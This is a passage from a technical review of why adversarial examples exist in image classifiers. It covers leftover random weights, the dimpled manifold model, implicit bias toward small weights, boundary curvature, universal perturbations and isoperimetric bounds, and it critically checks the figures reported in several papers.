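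A network's starting weights may explain part of that loss. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied two-layer networks whose training data lie in a linear subspace. The hidden units' weights start at random, with variance 1/d, and only these weights change during training. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights w, because the gradient of w · x with respect to w is the input x. These multiples lie in the subspace, so the part of w perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.

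A rough calculation shows how much that leftover part matters. In their setting, a network with m hidden units has output weights of 1/√m or −1/√m. If about half the units are on, the leftover parts add up to a gradient of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-k}{2d}}$$

which is about 0.7 when k is much smaller than d, whatever the width. A lead of 1 then disappears within a step of about 1.4, a small fraction of the typical input length of √d. This is the fragility of a random network, preserved in exactly the directions that training can't reach. Smaller starting weights would reduce it, and so would weight decay, since nothing in the loss would restore what the decay removes. In a deeper network, training also changes the later layers, which can amplify or suppress the leftover part.

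### A boundary with dimples

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that deep networks bend their boundary around the manifold. The images can be pictured as a flat sheet halfway up a box, with cats and dogs mixed across it. According to the model, the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, just above the cats and just below the dogs, rather than standing upright between the groups as we might expect.

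The argument is that misclassified images pull on the boundary more than correctly classified ones do. If the boundary starts well above one part of the sheet, and the network classifies everything beneath it as a cat, the dogs there are errors and training pulls the boundary down towards them. The cats are already classified correctly and have little effect. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the errors are cats and they pull it up. In both cases it moves towards the images, which Shamir and colleagues call the clinging phase. In the dimpling phase that follows, training pushes the boundary slightly past groups of examples on the wrong side, which leaves shallow bulges.

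The bulges can be shallow if the score changes steeply as you move off the sheet. For an image with a lead of 5, the boundary must be 0.5 away if the score changes by 10 per unit of height, but only 0.05 away if it changes by 100. With the steeper score, the boundary can pass between neighbouring cats and dogs with only gentle bends, but it lies within 0.05 of every image.

Shamir and colleagues trained a network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in a square, and on points in a plane inside a cube, and watched the boundary move. It moved close to the data in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then bent to separate points with different labels.

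For real images, they had to estimate the manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds it from them. Changing each number slightly gives k directions, which they treated as lying along the manifold. They then compared an unrestricted gradient attack with one restricted to those directions and one restricted to the perpendicular directions. The CIFAR-10 images were planes and cars, and the ImageNet images were goldfish and white sharks. The last column gives Fawzi and colleagues' estimate for k random directions, √(d/k).

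| Images | k | d | Unrestricted change | Change along the manifold | Ratio | Ratio for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The perpendicular attack needed changes only 1% to 3% longer than the unrestricted one. Shamir and colleagues take these results as support for their model, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that an attacker limited to so few directions would need much longer changes even if the directions had nothing to do with images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the manifold directions were more useful to the attacker than random ones would have been. Only on CIFAR-10 did the attacker need longer changes than the number of dimensions alone would predict.

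Their own comparison with random vectors supports the same conclusion. Unrestricted adversarial changes were closer to perpendicular than random vectors on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST or ImageNet. They suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can handle it, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

The estimate of the manifold is also rough. They report average distances between an image and its reconstruction of 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, all longer than the unrestricted adversarial changes. The mean squared errors they report imply shorter distances, but for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even these exceed the adversarial changes. They use only the directions of the reconstructed surface, so the surface need not pass through the image, but those directions could be wrong at the image.

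The pictures are more persuasive. Changes along the manifold coloured a plane like a bird and shortened its wings, or added a loop to a 7 to make it a 9, while changes perpendicular to the manifold looked like noise. Some of this difference comes from the method, because changes along an autoencoder's directions tend to look like parts of pictures. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

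### Small weights and shared units

A result about gradient descent explains such transfer, at least for shallow networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks trained on n inputs of length √d. They assume that every pair of inputs is nearly perpendicular, neither class is rare, and n is small. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, n can be at most (d + 1)/3, or 1,024 for d = 3,072. If they point in random directions, n can grow only about as fast as √d.

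They first show that a robust network exists by giving each training input its own hidden unit. With perpendicular inputs, the unit for xⱼ can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{2\,x_j \cdot x}{d} - 1\right)$$

whose inner sum is 1 at xⱼ and −1 at every other training input. The network adds the outputs of one class's units and subtracts those of the other. A change of length t alters each sum by at most 2t/√d, so no unit switches until t reaches √d/2, or about 28 for d = 3,072. If inner products between inputs can be as large as cd, for some c below 1, the theorem still guarantees a distance of (1 − c)√d/4.

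Gradient descent favours a different network. Vardi and colleagues use an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network fits the training data well enough, under the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

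Here θ contains all the weights and added constants, and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. Training tends towards small weights that still give every input a lead of 1, though not necessarily the smallest such weights.

An example shows why small weights can mean a close boundary. With 1,000 perpendicular inputs in 3,072 dimensions, half in each class, the robust network's squared weights and constants add up to at least about 2,000, mostly because of the constants that keep each unit off for other inputs. A network with only two hidden units can give the same leads with squared weights that add up to about 1.6. One unit's weights are a multiple of the sum of the positive inputs, and the other's are the same multiple of the sum of the negative inputs.

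However, each of these units responds to all 500 inputs of its class. An attacker can start from a positive input, subtract a little of every positive input and add a little of every negative one. These small changes all push the score the same way, so the answer changes after a distance of √(d/n), or about 1.75. The robust network withstands changes about 16 times as large.

The theorem covers every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width. Subtracting a single vector, proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ, from the positive training inputs and adding it to the negative ones reverses the network's answers on all of them. The vector's length is of order √(d/n). Because it depends only on the training data, it also works on every other two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from the same data. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the vector also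 reversed almost all the answers when the training set had many more than d examples, and that the size needed did not depend on the network's width.

With equal numbers in each class, the change points from one class average to the other. In the example, any two inputs are 78 apart but the class averages are only 3.5 apart, because averaging cancels most of the differences between inputs. Tanay and Griffin treated the boundary halfway between the averages as the least fragile one. That may be right if the boundary has to be flat, but in this example a bent boundary is far less fragile, and training doesn't produce it.

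This explanation also differs from the one based on leftover weights in the direction of the change. The sum of yᵢxᵢ lies within the subspace that the training inputs span, while the leftover weights act only outside it. A network could have both weaknesses, and removing one would not remove the other.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed two limits of this result with a theorem that concerns test inputs rather than training inputs and allows a training set of any size. The theorem assumes that the data form clusters around nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and that all inputs in a cluster have the same label. Gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new inputs well, even if the network has far more weights than there are training examples. But a change much shorter than √d can flip this network's classifications, while another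 two-layer network would remain correct under changes of order √d. The change depends only on the distribution of the data, so it can also cause errors in networks trained on different samples, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed on MNIST.

The condition on the clusters is strict. With d = 3,072 and exactly perpendicular centres, it allows nine clusters if the random variation within each has a length of about 1. If the variation is as long as the centres, the condition allows no clusters, even at the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet input. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Ordinary photographs are far from perpendicular to each other because all their pixel values are positive, although subtracting the average picture would make them closer to perpendicular.

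Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent on such data makes each hidden unit's weights an average of cluster centres, even though each centre would be a useful feature by itself. The network is then vulnerable to changes that point against the average, as the two-unit network was. They found the same averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust. When a label such as "animal" covers many clusters, the loss does not reward a network for keeping them apart.

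These theorems best explain why training produces a fragile network when a robust one exists. Keeping the weights small favors shared units, through which many small changes to the input can add up. But the theorems concern two-layer networks, and those about gradient flow describe the limit of training that continues indefinitely. Real training stops much earlier, so it helps to measure what happens during training.

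### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average boundary distance across training epochs in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that replaces the class scores with their linear approximations, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In their main example, a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs, they used 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

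Before training, the boundary was very close to the data, as the theorems about random networks predict. The average distance to the boundary rose sharply after one epoch, then fell for both training and test images, quickly at first and more slowly later. Networks with fully connected layers and networks trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern.

The distance from the data to the boundary was falling while the test error was still improving, so overfitting is not an obvious explanation. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples, the same network designs kept the distance relatively high, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the fall either.

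Ordinary training increases the leads. The distance to the boundary is roughly the lead divided by the slope, so if that distance falls, the slopes must be growing faster than the leads. This agrees with the dimpled model, in which the scores are steep. It is harder to explain with leftover weights alone, because their slope stays roughly constant while the lead grows, which would move the boundary away from the data.

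In 2021 experiments, Shamir and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary was small at the start, fell quickly during the first few epochs, and then fluctuated without falling further. The boundary approaches the data early in training in both studies, but their results differ for later epochs. The initial jump that Mickisch and colleagues found also doesn't fit a boundary that simply moves in from a distance. Humayun and colleagues found that accuracy under attack can rise again with much longer training, so the late trend may depend on when training stops.

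All of these distances come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. If DeepFool's effectiveness changes as the network trains, the curves could reflect that change as well as any change in the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues recommended checking the distances with other attacks and with proven lower bounds.

### Errors along the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found adversarial examples on the data manifold as well as off it, so freedom off the manifold is not the whole explanation. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but an attacker who stays on an approximation of it can also find inputs that a network gets wrong. They argue that resisting these on-manifold attacks is essentially the same as generalising well, since the network might meet such inputs in normal use.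 More training data should therefore help against them. They also report that better generalisation from extra data does not worsen robustness to ordinary attacks.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell recount that Justin Gilmer and his co-authors experimented with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so only one direction leads off it, and a large codimension can't explain these examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the training points were too sparse to cover such a large surface. When they sampled the manifold densely in their own experiments, adversarial examples still appeared next to it.

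Real training sets resemble the sparse case more than the dense one. If MNIST digits vary in 16 ways, the number used for the autoencoder, a grid with just two values for each has 65,536 points, more than the 60,000 training images. With 128 ways, the grid has about 3 × 10³⁸ points. A network can generalise without training on every grid point, but we should expect some errors along the manifold as well as off it.

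How serious these errors are depends on how far away they lie. On MNIST, the average change along the manifold was 3.68, not far below the 4.6 at which Tanay and Griffin's image changes for linear classifiers were easy to see. A change that large may turn the digit into a different one, and then the network's new answer isn't wrong. On ImageNet, the average was 0.85, which is about half a brightness step for each of the 150,528 values. If the autoencoder's directions are even roughly right, the boundary is so close to those photographs along the manifold, as well as off it, that nobody could see the difference. A lack of constraint off the manifold can't explain why the boundary is also so close along it.

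## Do adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or in broad regions?

A decision boundary close to an image could enclose a tiny region of misclassified inputs or border one that stretches across much of the input space. Szegedy and colleagues suspected the first, calling adversarial examples "pockets" and comparing them to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Similarly, they suggested, adversarial examples might almost never appear in a test set and still exist next to nearly every test image. They added that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

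The comparison cannot hold exactly for a network with continuous scores. If a wrong class leads by s at some input, and the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance, then that class still leads everywhere within s/L of the input. Every adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a ball of other adversarial examples, and every correctly classified image by a ball of correctly classified inputs. The comparison could still hold loosely, with adversarial examples occupying small, separate regions scattered around each image.

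The rarity of errors under random noise does not support even the looser version of the pocket claim. Random noise also seldom crosses a flat boundary with half of the input space behind it, because in d dimensions the noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to do so. Distinguishing pockets from broad regions therefore requires other measurements.

### Counting the ways across

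Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular changes fool a network at a single image. For a flat boundary at distance r, the answer depends only on r and the allowed length ε. A change of length ε crosses the boundary if its component along the normal is at least r, which is a fraction r/ε of its length. The squares of these fractions add up to at most 1 over any set of perpendicular changes, so the number of changes k satisfies

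$$k \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^2$$

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many perpendicular changes exist, after rounding down and capping the number at d, and used the gradient to construct them. On MNIST, with ε = 5, they found an average of 44 that fooled a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of only 15 fooled the first, and 2 of those also fooled the second.

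These counts depend heavily on ε, the maximum length of the allowed change. A flat boundary 0.75 away from a digit would give 44 directions at ε = 5 and 177 at ε = 10. The count therefore shows how close the boundary is relative to ε, but is weak evidence about the shape of the region behind it. A change of length 5 is also more than twice as long as the ones Szegedy and colleagues needed on MNIST.

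The directions may not even have been perpendicular. Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range before passing the altered images to the network, and clipping changes the angles between directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular. They found the same flaw in a 2018 study by Warren He, Bo Li and Dawn Song, which measured boundary distances along 784 random directions meant to cover the whole MNIST input space.

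*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports a similar count for Inception v3, a larger image network. A search around 500 test images found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of them. For an adversarially trained version, at the two larger limits on the size of the change, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the others had at least 90. The paper attributes the 80% result to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary much.

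Comparing models gives better evidence against pockets, because accidental pockets would be unlikely to appear in the same places in very different models. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance from MNIST digits to the decision boundaries of a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digits, in both adversarial and random directions. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digits but only 0.32 from the boundary of another undefended network.

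### One region or many

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether a decision region is a single connected piece. They drew a straight line between two inputs that a network assigns to the same class. If the line left the region, they searched for the smallest change that would move the line's midpoint back into it. They repeated the procedure on both halves until the whole path stayed inside.

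The experiment used CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, and tested 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. Both inputs in a pair were assigned to the same class. The first was always an ordinary image of that class. Depending on the setting, the second was another ordinary image of the class, a picture of something else altered so that the network put it in the class, or random noise altered in the same way. Every pair could be joined by a path that stayed within the class, and the path was usually close to a straight line. So a picture of something else that the network mistakes for a puma lies in the same region as real pumas.

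However, the method makes such paths easy to find, because whenever the line leaves the region, the search moves it back with the kind of change that networks are vulnerable to. The test also checks only sampled points along the path, so it could miss a narrow gap. Even a continuous path wouldn't establish that the region is wide, since a narrow passage could connect the same points.

The regions are not convex. The straight line between two random images of a class stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern for correctly classified test images of ships. Each image was connected to at least 220 others by straight lines inside the region, and chains of such lines connected all the images. These counts do not establish the paper's claim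 that the region is star-shaped, which would require one point connected to every other point by straight lines inside the region.

### Fifty directions around each image

For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on. They kept every pixel value valid during the search, so they did not need to clip anything afterwards.

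They stopped at 50 directions, a limit they reached for every image. They also report accuracy after changes of several lengths along the first ten directions. The table converts these figures into the share of the 100 images whose boundary lay within each distance.

| Training | Direction | Within 0.1 | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 | Within 1 | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First | 46% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
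| Ordinary | Tenth | 12% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | First | 5% | 12% | 28% | 60% | 97% |
| Adversarial | Tenth | 0% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 81% |

After ordinary training, the boundary is not much further away in the tenth direction than in the first. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the first distance is more than 0.1 and the tenth is at most 0.25, which is less than 2.5 times as far. A single flat boundary allows no more than six perpendicular changes within 2.5 times its distance, so it cannot account for the ten found for these images.

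Several flat boundaries could produce several adversarial directions, because an image in a ten-class problem has up to nine rival classes. But if the classifier were linear, then ignoring pixel limits, an exact search of this kind would find at most nine directions, because the normals of nine boundaries span at most nine dimensions. Finding 50 directions therefore suggests that the boundaries bend, although a search that often misses the shortest change could also find extra directions.

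Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by the 50 directions to see how far away the boundary was between them. They did the same for smaller subspaces, starting with the one spanned by the first few directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, and more slowly than the number of dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them. If adversarial examples sat in isolated pockets, this should have happened for most images.

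The pattern was similar for a much larger residual network, and training affected the distances more than architecture did. An attacker who can change only part of the input also benefits when the boundary is close in many directions. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, point out that an attacker may control only a few input values, or only one of several types of input. If the boundary were close in only one direction, such an attacker often could not move the input in that direction.

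These measurements cover 50 of 3,072 dimensions, or 1.6%. The average distances are also probably too low, because they leave out every sampled direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, and the boundary is likely to be further away in those directions. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

On MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, the pixel limits matter even more. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. In six-dimensional subspaces around the ordinary network's digits, 90% of the sampled directions left the valid pixel range before reaching the decision boundary.

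### Which way the boundary bends

With Paiton and colleagues' choice of sign, positive curvature means that the boundary closes in around the image like a bowl, and negative curvature means that it recedes on all sides of its nearest point. If that nearest point is r away, then after a sideways step of length s the remaining distance to the boundary is about

$$r - \frac{\kappa s^2}{2}$$

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the step.

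To measure curvature, they trained networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the results may not carry over to ReLU networks. They examined boundary points in up to ten directions around each of 50 images. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative in others. In the ordinary network, the mean curvature over all directions tended to be negative near the images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so near the images than midway between them.

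Mean curvature matters for random noise because it equals the average curvature in a random direction. Suppose the boundary is at distance r = 0.2 in 3,072 dimensions and the noise has length 5. The noise would cross a flat boundary 1.3% of the time. If the curvature stays the same that far out, a mean of −0.01 moves the boundary 0.125 farther away and lowers the rate to about 0.016%, while a mean of +0.01 raises it to about 20%. An attacker can ignore the mean and choose the few directions in which the boundary curves toward the input.

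In most cases, Sutton and colleagues' networks failed under random noise more often than the flat-boundary formula predicts. The negative mean curvature found in other networks makes it less likely that boundaries bending towards the input caused the extra failures, but nobody has measured the curvature of Sutton and colleagues' networks.

Some of the negative curvature may come from measuring at the boundary point nearest the image. If that point is a distance r away, positive curvature there cannot exceed 1/r, because a more sharply curved boundary would come closer than r somewhere else. Negative curvature has no such limit. On a wavy surface, the nearest point also tends to be on a bump facing the image. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature at boundary points between two test images.

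The 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues also found a bias towards negative curvature, but it may not mean the same thing. They examined two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images and found the boundary almost flat in most directions. Their formula uses the difference between two classes' scores, so the sign of the curvature depends on which score is subtracted from the other. If the other class's score is subtracted from that of the image's own class, as their definitions suggest, negative curvature means the boundary closes in. But a companion paper by much of the same team draws positive curvature as closing in. Until someone settles which sign convention the 2017 study used, its bias does not confirm the later result.

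Paiton and colleagues also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known, and reported large errors. For a formula from a 2016 paper by Ben Poole and co-authors, one extra zero in the list of curvatures would cause exactly these errors, but in 3,072 dimensions one zero hardly matters. Another formula, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, treats the gradient's length as 1 and fails badly when the length is different. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the original calculations may still have been correct.

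### One change that fools a network on many images

A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters a network's answer on most images. Attackers can compute it once and add it to any image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains how such perturbations can exist, first with flat decision boundaries and then with curved ones.

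Suppose the boundary near each image is flat, and the normals at all the images lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A random direction in that subspace has a component of about 1/√m along each normal, so a change in that direction about √m times as long as r crosses the boundary for many images at once. For some images we have to subtract the change, because their boundaries lie on the opposite side. In a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most 9, so the change is at most about three times as long as r, while random noise on CIFAR-10 images would have to be about 55 times as long.

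In deep networks, the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model cannot fully explain why universal perturbations are so small.

In the curved model, the boundary near most images closes in along most directions of a shared subspace. A sideways step then reaches it after a distance of about √(2r/κ), which is 1 when r is 0.2 and κ is 0.4. The boundary closes in on both sides of the image, so the same change works without a switch of sign. With every distance measured in units of r, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation no longer than

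$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

Here κ is a lower limit on how strongly the boundary curves toward the image. The change fails on at most a share δ + β of the images, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that don't meet this limit. The first term allows for random directions that point slightly away from some images' boundaries, and it shrinks as m grows. With κ = 0.25, δ = 0.1 and m = 100, the length is about three times r. The theorem also provides a method: draw random vectors from the shared subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that this works remarkably well on deep networks.

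Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found evidence that the decision boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They took the most curved directions at 100 training images, combined them into 200 shared directions, and found that the boundary also bent strongly along the leading ones near new images. Noise within the subspace spanned by these 200 directions changed a network's answers much more often than noise outside it. The component of adversarial changes inside the subspace was 0.60 to 0.64 of their length, compared with 0.25 for random noise. Even 0.64 of the length is only 41% of the squared length, so most of the change still lay outside the subspace. The test on new images measured how strongly the boundary bent but not which way, so it does not show that the shared curvature is positive.

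A negative mean curvature does not rule out the curved model. If 200 directions had a curvature of +0.4 and the other 2,871 had −0.04, the mean would be about −0.01. Random noise would then meet a boundary that curves away from the image, while a universal perturbation could use the 200 directions in which the boundary curves toward it. Paiton and colleagues found positively curved directions at every boundary point, but did not test whether they were the same from image to image. Liu and Canu (2025) note in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* that most research still looks at adversarial directions for individual images.

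### How large is a class's region?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that adversarial examples exist because each class takes up far too much of the input space. They consider all the inputs to which a network assigns a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from images of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes the threshold. They then calculate the participation ratio,

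$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and D, the number of input dimensions, if they vary equally in all of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP gave similarly high values when a text description replaced the class, and a string of random letters scored as high as "a photo of a bedroom".

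Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower ratios tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had ratios of around 250. Most samples looked like noise, though a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one of these networks, the recognisable samples were a horse, a dog and a deer, whose classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They place an ellipsoid of d dimensions at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

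$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions.

For radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, the reported squared distances are about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives only 11 at full dimension because its derivation replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, close to the reported 50.

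A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The ordinary network in Paiton and colleagues' study had a boundary within 0.25 of nearly every image, so the model's distance is almost 30 times too long to explain adversarial examples. At full dimension, the model's distance also depends entirely on the radii. If they were all 1, the squared distance would be about 470, so a high-dimensional region can still be far away.

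A deeper problem with the argument is that the set Salvatore and colleagues define has full dimension in every network. When the scores are continuous, any input with more than 90% confidence has a small ball of such inputs around it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over directions, so samples from a ball of radius 0.01 have the same ratio as samples from a ball of radius 10. Contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues suggest, a ratio of 3,060 also cannot mean that a class fills nearly all of the input space. No input can have more than 90% confidence for two classes, so the ten regions do not overlap and cannot all fill most of the space.

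The ratio also depends on the starting noise. A million samples of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. In an ordinary network, a short step takes a noise image into any class, so the samples are still almost pure noise when the search stops. In a robust network, the gradient has to move them much further, and the ratio can fall if it moves them in similar directions. So the short distance can produce the high ratio, which is the reverse of the explanation Salvatore and colleagues propose.

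A classifier can be robust without having a low ratio. Tanay and Griffin's half-image classifier, for example, uses only the brightness of a picture's right half. Suppose it is 90% confident of "white" once that half is somewhat lighter than mid-grey. Brightening the right half of a noise image is then enough to reach that confidence, and the samples made this way still vary in nearly all 10,000 dimensions. Yet every picture the classifier has to sort is a distance of about 35 from the boundary.

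The evidence from the 18 networks is a correlation, which adversarial training could explain by both lowering the ratio and raising robust accuracy. Training a network specifically to reduce the ratio would be a more direct test, but nobody had done this with any of the 18. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its classes had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, so considerable robustness is possible at high ratios.

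In ordinary networks, random noise was very close to inputs that the network confidently assigned to each class. Real images of other things were slightly closer than noise to inputs confidently classified as trucks. Images are therefore close to the region of a wrong class even when they look nothing like that class.

### Near every image, yet missed by noise

Suppose an image sits at the centre of a box whose sides are flat decision boundaries, 0.2 away in both directions along each of 3,072 perpendicular axes. Random noise of length 2 is ten times the distance to each boundary, but it spreads over all the axes and changes each coordinate by only about 0.04. It moves the image out of the box about once in 11,000 tries. Misclassified points can therefore lie close to an image in thousands of perpendicular directions and still almost never show up in random tests.

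The corners of such a box are 11 away from the image, and most random directions go far before they meet a side. In Paiton and colleagues' subspaces, the boundary usually stayed much closer between the directions they had found. Noise hits a boundary more easily when the boundary is equally close in every direction of a subspace. Random noise of length L in d dimensions has a component of about L√(k/d) within a k-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is r away in every direction of that subspace, the noise crosses it once L exceeds about r√(d/k). With k = 50 and d = 3,072, that is about eight times r.

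Sutton and colleagues' noise tests put a rough upper limit on k. For about 59% of the CIFAR-10 images on which their attack could fool the network, none of 2,000 random changes ten times as long as the attack's altered the answer. If the boundary had surrounded those images at the attack's distance in more than about 31 dimensions, noise of that length would usually have crossed it. This result is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' 50 directions, because Sutton and colleagues' networks were small and had only two classes, and the boundary is further away in some of the 50 directions. On this evidence, the boundary can closely surround a typical CIFAR-10 image in dozens of dimensions, but probably not in hundreds.

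## Would any rule that makes some errors be fragile in high dimensions?

According to a rival explanation, even a tiny set of errors lies close to most inputs when the space has thousands of dimensions, whatever the set's shape. If so, pockets, broad regions and curvature may matter less than they seem to, and a classifier can avoid adversarial examples only by making almost no errors.

### Why a small set comes close to everything

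The argument rests on the isoperimetric inequality. In its classical form, this says that a ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with the same volume, so a thin coat of paint adds less to a ball than to any other shape. Other versions measure a set by the share of random points it contains. For Gaussian noise, the set that gains least from a coat is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and a set contains a share Φ(a) of it, the set and a coat of thickness ε together contain at least

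$$\Phi\left(a + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong, so that a is −2.33. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ. For a 32-by-32 colour image, 4.65σ is a short distance, since a typical noisy copy is 55σ from the original and 78σ from any other noisy copy. In three dimensions the same result would be trivial, because the noise is only about 1.7σ long.

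Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives the usual rate for points scaled to a length of about 1: the share of points more than ε away from a set of fixed size shrinks on the order of exp(−dε²).

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the inequality to trained networks. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies have an error no further away than

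$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. A flat boundary attains this limit exactly. For a given error rate in noise, then, no shape keeps errors further from the typical noisy copy than a flat boundary does. If the boundary is flat, the formula also gives the distance from the original image to its nearest error.

In one ImageNet example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, a flat boundary with this error rate would be 3.09σ, or about 0.25, from the photograph, while the noise has a length of about 31. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at a distance of 0.189. The poodle region is therefore about as close as a flat boundary would be, so the 0.1% error rate is enough to explain its closeness.

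However, an attack that could target any class made the network classify the photograph as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies in the indri class. If the true share is much lower, the boundary must curve away from the photograph.

Lowering the error rate raises the limit only slowly. To double the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 at the same noise level, the network would have to make about one error in 3 billion noisy copies instead of one in 1,000.

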